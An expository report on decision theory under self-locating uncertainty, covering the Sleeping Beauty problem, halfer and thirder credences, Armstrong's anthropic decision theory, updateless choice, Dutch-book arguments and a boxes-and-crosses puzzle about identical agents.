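# Deciding now for future copies of oneself when it is open which copy one will be and what that copy will want

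## What is left open when an agent may be one of several copies

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Nearly all of it assumes that the agent knows who it is and what time it is. Philosophers call uncertainty about either of these self-locating uncertainty. An agent with this uncertainty may know everything else about the world and still not know which person or copy it is, or which moment it is in.

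Suppose a clinic will copy a man tonight while he sleeps. Tomorrow two people will wake in identical rooms, each with all his memories up to this evening. The clinic will bring breakfast to only one of them, and the man has to order it now. Even knowing this, he may be unsure how much the breakfast is worth to him. It may be worth half as much as a normal breakfast, because he has an even chance of waking up as the one who gets it, or the full amount, because he cares about both people and one of them is sure to eat. If copying can change people's tastes, he must also decide whether to order what he likes this evening or what the eater will like. If the clinic instead fed both copies and took their orders in the morning, they would think alike and order the same thing, and each could wonder whether he was choosing one breakfast or two.

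### Expected utility, and the blanks that copying leaves in it

Ordinary uncertainty has a standard treatment. The agent lists the possible states of the world and gives each a credence, which is how probable it thinks that state is. It scores the outcome its act would have in each state with a number called a utility, multiplies each utility by that state's credence, and adds the results. If someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain and their utility rises evenly with money, a bet that pays £10 if it rains is worth £3 to them.

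The adding-up assumes the axiom of independence, which says that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that yields A with probability p, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B instead of A. Only one state of the world is real, so what would happen in one state should not affect how one ranks outcomes in another. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, noticed in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that this reasoning fails when p is the probability of being at some place in the world, because A and C can then both happen.

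In his example, an original and a clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives them vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. They want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works, so both press C. "Immunises me with vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on which vaccine the other one gets. An agent can instead assign utility to the result for the pair, but that result is the same whether the agent is the original or the clone, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the calculation.

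It is still possible to write down a sum that covers such cases, so long as one leaves some blanks in it:

EU(a) = Σⱼ Σᵢ c(i, j) · Gᵢ(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Here a is the act, the outer sum runs over possible worlds j, and the inner sum runs over the n copies who exist in that world. The term c(i, j) is the credence that world j is the actual one and that one is copy i in it. The numbers u₁ to uₙ measure how good the outcome of a in that world is by each copy's values, and Gᵢ combines them into a single number. The formula leaves four things to be specified separately: the credence c, the responsibility one takes for other copies' acts (which affects the u's), the aggregation rule G, and the values from which the u's come. If every world holds exactly one copy, the inner sum has one term, so there is nothing to aggregate and there are no other copies to be responsible for.

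*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses "CDT+X" for causal decision theory combined with any theory X of self-locating belief. It requires X to be independent of the utility function, which keeps an agent's credence about which copy it is separate from what it wants.

Responsibility matters because copies who reason alike will choose alike. A follower of causal decision theory counts only what her own act causes, so she ignores her copies' matching choices. A follower of evidential decision theory counts those choices too, because she considers everything she should expect to be true given her own choice. The rest of this report calls the first approach individual responsibility and the second total responsibility.

 

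Armstrong (2016), in *Anthropics*, complained that work on these problems had focused on probabilities and ignored whether the copies see their actions as linked.

The aggregation rule settles whose welfare counts and how to combine it. Armstrong (2017) remarks in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that it is not obvious a person would give up a chocolate so that a copy with whom she shares no memory of the day could have three. She might say that the copy is somebody else. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was the wrong test. In Moore and Gottlieb's summary of his view, in *Never forget where you came from*, some future copies would not be me, yet I would have just as much reason for special concern about them. Someone who accepts that must still choose between adding the copies' utilities and averaging them. The two rules rank acts alike when every possible world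 has the same number of copies. When one world has one copy and another has two, a benefit to each copy counts twice in the larger world under the sum but once under the average.

An agent that expects to want something else tomorrow can try to bind its successor, meaning any later agent that continues the present one. It might put money in escrow or, like Ulysses, have itself tied to the mast. Armstrong assumes that agents can make such commitments, except when the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. His principle therefore does not cover successors whose values have changed, and it leaves open whose values should be used to judge the outcome in those cases.

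### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Most of the argument about the credence c has been about one puzzle, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought to philosophers' attention. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. Whatever the result, they wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. They wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what credence should she give to heads?

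One answer is 1/2, because she already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake, so she has learned nothing. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 in two steps. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so she should give those two possibilities equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers need the result only for Tuesday and might not have tossed the coin yet. Monday-and-heads is therefore as likely as Monday-and-tails, so all three possibilities are equally likely and each gets 1/3.

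In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's incubator, a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads, or two people in separate, identical rooms on tails. The arithmetic is the same, but nobody exists beforehand who could have made plans for the people in the rooms, and those people may feel no loyalty to one another.

Two general rules yield the two answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, one keeps the ordinary probability of each world and treats oneself as a random pick from the observers who exist in it. If P(j) is the ordinary probability of world j and nⱼ is the number of observers there, the probability of being any particular one of them is P(j)/nⱼ. Beauty then gives 1/2 to Monday-and-heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings, which makes her a halfer. To apply the rule, one must also choose a reference class, the set of observers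 who count as like oneself. Armstrong uses all the Beauties woken in the experiment.

Under the self-indication assumption, one treats oneself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, given what one knows. Each observer in world j has probability P(j) divided by the expected number of observers. For Beauty that is 1/2 divided by 3/2, or 1/3, so she is a thirder. The gap between this and the self-sampling assumption widens as the number of observers on tails grows. If the incubator made nine people on tails, heads would still have probability 1/2 under the self-sampling assumption, but 1/10 under the self-indication assumption.

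Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. A halfer who learns that it is Monday and updates normally ends up with a credence of 2/3 in heads, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Some halfers stay at 1/2, but they have to redefine conditional probability to do so. Thirders face Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, who reasons as they do and is almost certain that the universe is the one with a trillion trillion times more observers, even against strong experimental evidence.

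The axioms of probability do not decide between the halfer's and the thirder's answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, treats each pair of a coin result and a day as a possible outcome, and finds that both answers satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms (roughly, that no probability is negative, that they total one, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add). To choose between them, he needs further principles. One is that an outsider and Beauty should agree about the coin once they have shared all their information. Together with indifference between the rooms or days one might be in, this leads to the thirder's answer. Another is that Beauty's credences about the world should match the outsider's from the start, which leads to 1/2. Barlow proves that no assignment of probabilities can satisfy all of his principles unless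 the number of observers is fixed in advance.

The axioms narrow down c without settling it. They do not bear on the other three blanks, which are responsibility, aggregation and the choice of values, because these are not probabilities. Two agents could have the same flawless credences while one adds up her copies' gains and the other ignores every copy but herself.

Some philosophers have hoped to infer the credence Beauty should have from the bets she should accept. Vincent Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), found that a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her overall expected payout, and that a halfer sometimes does not. But he proved this for problems in which the payouts from different wakings add up, so the result already depends on a choice of aggregation rule and, through causal decision theory, on a choice about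 responsibility. Armstrong similarly objects that betting arguments for 1/3 assume something about how much each copy values the others. He also observes that an evidential decision theorist with a halfer's credences generally acts like a causal decision theorist with a thirder's, so one cannot infer the credence from the behaviour (the prices Beauty should pay for a bet show this in detail).

### Identical copies who disagree

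Exact copies can want different things if their values are indexical, meaning that the content of those values depends on who or when "I" is. Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries, so they may end up on opposite sides of a war. A selfish Beauty who wants every chocolate for herself also has indexical values. On tails, her two wakings disagree about which of them should get the chocolate, even though their minds are identical.

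Non-indexical values are about the state of the world and stay the same whoever holds them. An agent that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible does not mind which of its copies makes them. Its copies can differ in what they know, but they never compete over the result. Every copy scores a given world identically, so part of the formula is in effect already filled in. With indexical values, Gᵢ depends on i, and learning which copy one is can change what one wants.

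### Updateless choice

There is also a way of deciding in which the agent never asks which copy it is. Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it became known as updateless decision theory. By the definition in LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, the best agent is the one with the best policy, where a policy is a mapping from observations to actions and the agent rates it by the beliefs it held before observing anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. For every possible policy f, the agent computes

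EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. It finds the policy with the highest total, and when an observation X arrives it does whatever that policy prescribes for X.

Dai's worked example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while refusing has an expected value of zero. An updateless agent therefore pays, even after seeing the coin land heads. Causal and evidential decision theorists would refuse at that point, though before the toss they would have seen the value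 of agreeing to pay.

Not everyone accepts that this is a fault in them. A commenter under Dai's post on the axiom of independence argued for keeping the $100, because the game is over and nothing one does now can earn money in the other branch. Another replied that one should instead judge the two strategies from before the branches split, when paying comes out ahead.

Updateless choice settles two of the open questions for an agent with copies. The agent picks one policy for all the copies who will make the same observations, so it takes account of everything they do. It also weights each world by the probability that world had before anyone woke, so it needs no credence about which copy it is. Updateless choice does not supply the utility function. Dai's algorithm starts with one defined over whole histories, so someone must already have decided whether to add up or average the value of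 the copies' breakfasts, and whether that value depends on this evening's tastes or tomorrow's.

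## Sleeping Beauty's bet: one price from different probabilities

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong uses this bet to turn the puzzle about her credence into a question about what she should do, namely the most she should pay for the coupon. First suppose that all her winnings and losses go to a charity, so that she cares only about the total, and that each extra pound does as much good as the last.

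If the coin landed heads, she gets one offer, and buying loses her the price, x. If it landed tails, she gets an offer on Monday and another on Tuesday. She can't tell the two days apart, so she will give the same answer on both. Write p for her credence in tails when she wakes, and r for the number of purchases she takes herself to be deciding on if the coin landed tails. Under individual responsibility r is 1, and under total responsibility it is 2. By her own reckoning, buying gains the charity

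p · r · (1 − x) − (1 − p) · x

and she should buy whenever this is above zero, which means at any price below

x = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

A halfer's p is 1/2 and a thirder's is 2/3, so there are four cases.

| | Individual responsibility | Total responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A halfer who counts only her own purchase sees an even bet. If she also counts the purchase on the other day, she wins twice on tails and loses once on heads, so she will pay up to 2/3 of the prize. A thirder will pay the same amount counting only one purchase, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. A seller who sees Beauty pay 66p but refuse to pay 67p cannot tell whether she is a halfer counting both purchases or a thirder counting one.

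Both routes to 2/3 have general versions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies decision problems in which a single player forgets earlier moves, and describes two ways of solving them. One combines evidential decision theory with "generalized double halving" (double halfers keep a credence of 1/2 in heads even after learning that it is Monday). The other combines causal decision theory with "generalized thirding".

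### Counting the second waking twice

The thirder who takes total responsibility will buy the coupon at 75p. Suppose she goes through the experiment 100 times and the coin lands heads in 50 of them. In the heads runs she buys 50 worthless coupons, which costs the charity £37.50. In the tails runs she buys 100 coupons, and the charity gains 25p on each, or £25 in total. Overall, the charity loses £12.50. At 66p a coupon, it would have gained £1.

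If the charity's balance is the standard, her mistake is to count the second waking twice. A thirder thinks tails more likely than heads only because there are two wakings on tails, which doubles the odds. She then doubles her winnings for the same reason, which gives odds of 4 to 1 where the charity needs 2 to 1. The error in the odds grows with the number of wakings. With nine wakings on tails, the right price would be 9/10, but she would pay up to 81/82. The halfer who takes individual responsibility errs in the other direction. She never counts the second waking, so she turns down coupons at 60p that would have made the charity £10 over the same hundred runs.

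*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024; EDT is evidential decision theory) quotes a version of the problem without any sleeping, from Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment. An agent has 50% credence in a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is 99% reliable shows the answer "true". Christiano thinks the agent should clearly bet at 99%. But suppose many copies of the agent are consulting such calculators. About 99 times as many copies will see "true" if the statement is true as if it is false. An agent that updates its odds to 99 to 1, and then also counts the winnings of every copy that sees the same answer, will bet at odds of 9,801 to 1.

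### Armstrong's way round the credence

Armstrong responds by leaving p out of his anthropic decision theory. ("Anthropic" describes reasoning that starts from one's own existence.) The theory starts from what halfers and thirders agree on: the coin is fair, the copies are identical, Beauty has a certain utility function, and maximising expected utility is right in ordinary cases. He then adds up to three principles, depending on the case.

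One is his assumption about binding commitments, which he calls anthropic diachronic consistency. On Sunday, Beauty knows that there is one of her and that the coin has an even chance of landing tails. If her copies buy at x, the charity can expect

½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive below 2/3. She therefore wants her copies to buy below that price and refuse above it, and she commits them to doing so. At no point does she need a credence about what day it is.

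The incubator case has no Sunday on which anyone could have made the commitment. Armstrong gets the same price from a principle he calls irrelevant outside details, under which identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide the same way however they came to be there. To motivate it, he supposes that an additional amnesia potion has made Beauty forget her life before Monday, though she still has her preferences and knows how the experiment works. Someone offers to restore her memories, for a fee, just long enough for her to decide about the coupon. Armstrong thinks she should refuse, since nothing she might remember bears on the choice.

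When the coupon's proceeds go to the copies themselves, the most Beauty will pay depends on whether she cares about their total or average welfare, even though the coin is fair in both cases. If she adds up their welfare, the sum is the same as for the charity, and she pays up to 2/3. If she averages it, two copies who each gain 1 − x on tails count for no more than one, so the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x and her limit is 1/2.

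The average also depends on whom she includes. Suppose she averages over her copies and Ω people outside the experiment. The average gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) and the average loss on heads is x/(1 + Ω), so her limit is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This limit is 1/2 with nobody else, 4/7 with one other person, and just under 2/3 with a large population. Armstrong points out that halfers have a very similar difficulty, because their credences depend on which observers they put in the reference class.

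Selfish copies want different things, so commitments made on Sunday don't bind them. Armstrong therefore needs a further principle for them, irrelevant inside details, under which agents should decide alike in any two situations where the same joint decisions are possible and lead to the same utilities for each agent. A follower of causal decision theory could object that this principle assumes from the start that the copies' choices are linked. Armstrong answers that she would still want other agents, including her own future copies, to follow it.

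| What Beauty cares about | Highest price | Who else pays it |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, and nobody's welfare | 2/3 | Halfer with total responsibility, thirder with individual |
| The sum of her copies' welfare | 2/3 | Halfer with total responsibility, thirder with individual |
| The average of her copies' welfare | 1/2 | Halfer with individual responsibility |
| Only herself | 1/2 or 2/3, depending on whom she counts as herself (the case of Jack and Roger turns on this) | As above |

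None of these attitudes leads to a price of 4/5. To reach that price, Beauty would have to think each copy's gain was worth twice as much when there were two copies.

The last column shows who pays the same price, but not what Beauty believes. A thirder can also arrive at 1/2 by averaging. If she counts only what her own purchase does to the average, buying on tails adds (1 − x)/2, which becomes (1 − x)/3 when weighted by her credence of 2/3 in tails. The loss on heads, weighted by her credence of 1/3, is x/3, and the two are equal when x is 1/2. So knowing that Beauty would pay at most 1/2 is not enough to conclude that she is a halfer.

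All this assumes that the copies are identical and know it. To cover agents who are merely similar, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both choose the same". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make decisions that fit it. An agent follows anthropic decision theory if it adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility with the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. In Armstrong's example, each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, and the coupon is worth an extra 5p to a copy that likes it. The copies can still count on agreeing when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above £2/3. Between those prices they can't, because assuming that they would agree could lead them to choose differently.

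Armstrong does not claim this is the ideal decision theory. Non-identical agents may disagree over how to divide the gains from cooperating, and he assumes they have agreed on a way to do it.

### Candy bars

In an online exchange, a critic objected to Armstrong with a case in which a fair coin creates one person on heads and two on tails. Each person can bet on tails and wants only candy bars for themselves. The critic describes two versions. In one, a person who wakes up has a credence of 1/3 in being each of the three possible people. In the other, they have a credence of 1/2 in being the person in the heads world and 1/4 in being each of the people in the tails world.

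In the version with the thirds, someone who maximises the candy they expect to eat has a 2/3 chance of being in the tails world, so they will pay up to 2/3 of a bar for a bet that wins one bar on tails. In the other version they will pay up to 1/2. Anthropic decision theory, as the critic applies it, ignores these credences. An agent that averages, which the critic takes to represent selfishness, pays 1/2 in both versions, and an agent that adds pays 2/3 in both. The critic concludes that no fixed rule gets the most candy in both versions.

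Armstrong replied that the critic had left out part of the problem, because one can't specify a person's credence about who they are without also saying which theory of self-location produced it. He added that, under any given theory, this credence can change only if something else about the world changes too. The critic tried to find evidence that would shift only the credence. Cancelling some of the experiments would not work, because an outside observer would notice. Armstrong argued that keeping Beauty awake for longer on tails would not work either, because if she could feel how long she had been awake, this would be ordinary evidence about the coin, which his theory could use like any other.

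The critic's arithmetic is correct. A theory that uses no credence about who one is gives the same answer to two problems that differ only in that credence. But Armstrong is right that no one could set up both versions with the same coin, and this matters more than he suggested in the exchange. Under the self-sampling assumption, a fair coin yields the version with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the version with three probabilities of 1/3 needs a coin that lands tails two times in three. An averaging agent pays 1/2 for a bet on the fair coin and 2/3 for a bet on the biased one, which are the prices the critic asked for. Under the self-indication assumption, a fair coin yields the thirds, and the other version needs a coin that lands heads two times in three. An agent that adds pays 2/3 for a bet on the fair coin and 1/2 for a bet on the biased one, which are again the prices the critic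 asked for. Once the theory of self-location is fixed, one aggregation rule tracks expected candy in both versions.

The critic also complained that Armstrong was adjusting a free parameter after seeing the credences, and this complaint still stands. It is fair if there is a right answer to who one probably is. A person who just wants to eat as much candy as possible would then have to work out that answer before choosing between adding and averaging, so the theory would save them no work.

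### Bets that lose whichever way the coin lands

Philosophers often test credences by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together lose money whatever happens. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* treats this as a special case of a broader method, which is to work out what a credence would lead Beauty to do and then ask whether doing it is reasonable.

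DiGiovanni takes his example from a 2010 work by the philosopher Briggs. On Sunday a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. She takes it because it is slightly better than fair. Each time she wakes, he offers her another bet that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. A thirder who takes total responsibility sees a 1/3 chance of losing $19.90 and a 2/3 chance of winning $5.10 twice, so she expects to gain about 17 cents and accepts. She ends up losing $4.70 overall whether the coin lands heads (she wins $15.20 and loses $19.90) or tails (she loses $14.90 and wins $10.20).

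In 2004, Hitchcock had used a similar scheme against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that loses $14.80 on heads and wins $15.10 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered a bet that wins $10.10 on heads and loses $9.90 on tails. A halfer who takes individual responsibility expects to gain 10 cents from this second bet, because she counts only one loss of $9.90. But on tails she makes it twice, so the Sunday and waking bets together again lose her $4.70 however the coin lands. Hitchcock has the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he never knows anything she doesn't.

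Neither scheme works on a Beauty who would pay up to 2/3 for the coupon. On waking, she accepts a bet only if, on Sunday, she would have expected to gain from accepting it at every waking. Bets that are all favorable under the same probabilities can't add up to a certain loss. The halfer with total responsibility and the thirder with individual responsibility both bet this way, so the bets don't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. Armstrong's objection about how much the copies value one another applies to both schemes, because a Beauty who regarded Tuesday's losses as someone else's would not accept that she had lost $19.80.

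One of these arguments does count against a credence whatever Beauty thinks about responsibility. Draper and Pust noticed in 2008 that a bookmaker can exploit a halfer whose credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. On Sunday, for instance, she might accept a bet that wins $12 on tails and loses $12 on heads. On Monday, the bookmaker tells her what day it is and then offers a bet she considers fair, which wins $9 on heads and loses $18 on tails. Together, the bets lose her $3 on heads and $6 on tails. She makes the second bet only once, so it doesn't matter whether she counts her copies' choices. The argument does not apply to double halfers.

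Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a sure loss for evidential decision theorists in a variant of the experiment. The loss occurs whichever credence they favour, so being a halfer does not prevent it. His argument requires that Beauty's choice be evidence about what she would do with different but "symmetric" information.

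An example with coloured paper shows how such information can cause trouble. Suppose the researchers show Beauty a red sheet on one of the two days and a blue one on the other, in random order. When she sees red, she can rule out the possibility that the coin landed heads and Monday's sheet was blue. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and the coin landed tails in two of them, so even a halfer now has a credence of 2/3 in tails. If she also assumes that she would make the same choice on seeing blue, she counts both days' winnings and pays up to 4/5. She is then vulnerable to the bets from Briggs too.

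The philosophical blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* observes that both halfers and thirders are open to Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but argues that this does not make a halfer irrational. In all these examples Beauty wants the same thing throughout. An agent can also face a sure loss because its values change when it finds out which copy it is, as in Room 1.

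### Why credences might not depend on bets

Armstrong concludes from the failure of these arguments that probability is the wrong tool for such problems. He points out that even the frequency of Beauty's correct guesses is ambiguous. If she says "tails" on every waking in 100 runs, she is right on about 100 of 150 wakings but in only about 50 of the 100 runs. One has to choose whether to count wakings or runs, which looks a lot like the choice between adding and averaging.

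A participant in another online discussion argued that exchange rates are not probabilities. In his example, God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one person lives on Monday and then the world ends. If it lands tails, someone else also lives on Tuesday. The person on Monday knows what day it is and has a credence of 1/2 that the other will exist. If she cares about him as much as herself, she should be willing to give up one piece of chocolate so that he gets two if he exists. If she is selfish, no amount of chocolate for him would be enough. Her exchange rate changes from 1:2 to 1:infinity, but her credence that he will exist is still 1/2.

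This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the theory of credence he was defending, which was less convincing. That theory was full non-indexical conditioning, which Neal (2006) proposed in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Under this theory, an agent updates on the fact that someone with exactly its memories and experiences exists, stated without words like "I" or "today". Another participant described identical copies who are each about to toss a coin twenty times. While they are identical, having more of them does not make it more likely that someone with their experiences exists. After the tosses it does, because each has probably seen a different sequence. They therefore know in advance that they will become more confident that the universe is large, whatever they see. The theory's defender gave it up, along with the idea that every sensible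 version of Sleeping Beauty must have one correct answer.

Others have found ways to fix the credence without a utility function. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, replaces Beauty with a robot that can't function without a memory module and gets a new one every day. He reaches the thirder's credence by the route already described, through indifference and shared information. He also finds that betting arguments give some support to the principle about sharing information, so bets may still have a modest role as evidence.

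DiGiovanni's defence is the most direct, because it covers the combination that gives 4/5. He is sympathetic to evidential decision theory and to rules, such as the self-indication assumption, on which learning one's own position can change one's credence about the world. He argues against a view he calls pragmatism, on which one should accept an updating rule only if one uses it to choose actions and those actions turn out well by the standards of decision theory.

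He argues that the sure loss is misleading. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, then by the time she wakes there is no longer a decision to make from Sunday's point of view. She thinks that tails is more likely and that her choice settles what happens on both days, so she has no reason to refuse the second bet. He also doesn't see why her beliefs about a coin should depend on whether she is an evidential or a causal decision theorist, or on how altruistic she is. He asks whether someone who would only ever make one decision, with no chance of a Dutch book, should have no beliefs at all.

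He also argues that refusing to update can be just as costly. God puts ten people in a room, picks one at random and tosses a coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails everyone does. God then offers each person in red a deal that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone in red who doesn't update still thinks heads has a probability of 1/2. If he considers only his own winnings, or doubts that the others will choose as he does, the deal looks excellent. But before the toss, each person had a 1 in 20 chance of winning $5 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $1, for an average loss of 25 cents.

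A commenter on DiGiovanni's post found his conclusion odd for another reason. Agents who could modify themselves would often choose to stop updating in this way, so in the long run hardly any agents would still do so, and the commenter doubted that such a rare practice could be correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would have had predecessors who bound them, and that he had none.

He is right that Beauty's loss of $4.70 is not evidence about how the coin landed. But the loss does give her a reason on Sunday to want her copies to follow a different decision rule, and he accepts this when he says she would commit if she could. An agent that has copies and can choose its own design should therefore correct the double counting in advance, which it can do without changing its credence.

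### Choosing credences to suit causal decision theory

Other work instead looks for credences that make causal decision theory give the right answers. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from a result that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997. If the only agents whose choices depend on one's own are exact copies, a thirder who follows causal decision theory could always accept the policy that looks best in advance. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer investigate whether this can be extended to predictors and to agents who are merely similar.

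Its main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, since the choice can't affect what is already inside. A predictor that is right 75% of the time could work by tossing a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only the opaque box. This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one agent on heads and two on tails, so a thirder has a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation.

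If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is then better by about $332,667 in expectation. Multiplying that by the expected number of agents, 1.5, gives $499,000, which is exactly how much better one box is when judged in advance ($750,000 against $251,000). As with the coupon, the thirder's credence takes the place of total responsibility.

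DiGiovanni would presumably ask why anyone should believe they might be inside a predictor. The paper suggests that even if the predictor doesn't simulate the agent, perhaps she should treat anything that will act exactly as she does as if it were a copy of her. This is the right kind of reason, but it is contentious because a prediction may not have any experiences to be uncertain about.

With this method, causal decision theory permits the policy that is best in advance, but it may permit others too. The method also requires other agents' behaviour to vary continuously with one's own policy. If they switched abruptly once one's probability of cooperating passed some threshold, for example, there might be no reasonable set of credences that leads a causal decision theorist to the best policy.

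## Boxes and crosses: identical agents who each value only what they make

All of Beauty's copies can care about the charity that gets the coupon's winnings. It is harder to say what identical agents should do if each values only what it produces. Armstrong worked up to this case in *three easy anthropic models and two hard ones*, a LessWrong post that came before his papers on anthropic decision theory.

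There are two possible worlds, each with probability 1/2. World 1 contains one agent and world 2 contains two identical ones. Each agent makes either one box or one cross, and can't tell which world it is in. A cross is worth 2 in both worlds. A box is worth 5 in world 1 and nothing in world 2. The two agents in world 2 have the same information and think alike, so they will make the same shape.

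Armstrong does not assign these agents credences about which world they are in. He wanted to work out the right decision first, "from a timeless perspective", and then look for methods that would lead an agent to it.

### Shapes that every agent values

Suppose the value of the shapes simply adds up. If the agents make crosses, there will be one cross in world 1 and two in world 2, so the expected utility is

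½ · 2 + ½ · (2 + 2) = 3

Boxes give ½ · 5 + ½ · (0 + 0) = 2.5, so the agents should make crosses.

Now suppose the agents only want there to be a cross or a box somewhere, so a second one adds nothing. Making crosses then gives ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2, while making boxes still gives 2.5, so the agents should make boxes.

In the next case, world 1 contains one proto-agent and world 2 contains two, and each proto-agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming an agent. World 2 is then about twice as likely as world 1 to contain an agent. Crosses have an expected utility of about 3 millionths and boxes about 2.5 millionths, so crosses are better again. This is true even if a second cross would add nothing, because world 2 almost never contains two agents. More generally, if each proto-agent has a chance q of becoming an agent, those who see no value in duplicates should make crosses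 when q is below 1/2 and boxes when it is above.

In this case, an agent that finds it exists has ordinary evidence for world 2. Armstrong thought the case seemed to support Neal's full non-indexical conditioning. The presumptuous philosopher would then be right to bet on the larger universe.

### Halving what a shape is worth

Now suppose each agent gets utility only from the shape it made. In world 2, an agent gets 2 from its own cross and nothing from the other agent's. Armstrong saw no obvious way to solve this, so he replaced it with a problem he thought was equivalent. In that problem, the agents value every shape in their world, as in the additive case, but the shapes in world 2 are worth half as much. Two crosses worth 1 each then give each agent there a utility of 2, the same as its own cross gave it in the original problem. The expected utility of crosses is ½ · 2 + ½ · (1 + 1)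 = 2, against 2.5 for boxes, so the agents should make boxes.

The swap leaves each agent's utility unchanged as long as both agents in world 2 make the same shape. If one made a cross and the other a box, they would get 2 and 0 in the original problem but 1 each in the replacement. This difference doesn't matter because identical agents won't make different shapes. But knowing what each agent gets in each world doesn't settle how much weight each world should have. In effect, Armstrong averages over the agents in a world and then weights the two worlds equally.

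A commenter asked why none of Armstrong's agents reasoned like a thirder. Two of the three situations such an agent might be in are in world 2, so its credence in world 1 is 1/3. The shape it makes is then worth, on average,

cross: ⅓ · 2 + ⅔ · 2 = 2

box: ⅓ · 5 + ⅔ · 0 = 5/3

so it makes a cross. These are the totals from the additive case, 3 and 2.5, divided by the expected number of agents, 1.5. The commenter concluded that agents who can't tell their possible circumstances apart should do the same thing whether they care about everyone's utility or only their own. He thought crosses were better because they give more utility per agent.

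Whether that is the right measure is exactly what is in dispute. In 100 runs, with each world coming up 50 times, there are 150 agents. If they all make crosses, each gets 2. If they all make boxes, 50 of them get 5 and the other 100 get nothing, which averages 5/3 per agent. But one could also average within each run first. Crosses then give 2 in every run, while boxes give 5 in half the runs and nothing in the rest, for an average of 2.5. Saying that each agent cares only about its own shape doesn't tell us which average to use, so Armstrong's halving is a choice. A halfer makes the same choice when she gives 1/2 to being the agent in world 1 and 1/4 to being each of the agents in world 2. (The case of Jack and Roger asks which average a selfish person should want.)

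The two calculations disagree only because of the value Armstrong gave to a box in world 1. Both would favour crosses if that box were worth 3 and boxes if it were worth 7, but they disagree for values between 4 and 6.

Armstrong replied that a thirder's credence would lead to his answers if combined with "division of responsibility". On the natural reading, an agent counts everything the matching decisions achieve but takes credit for only its share, which is half in world 2. When the values add up, its share for a cross in world 2 is half of 4, or 2, so a cross is worth 2 and a box 5/3, as before. When each agent values only its own shape, that share is half of 2, or 1, so a cross is worth ⅓ · 2 + ⅔ · 1 = 4/3. A box is still worth 5/3, so the agent makes a box.

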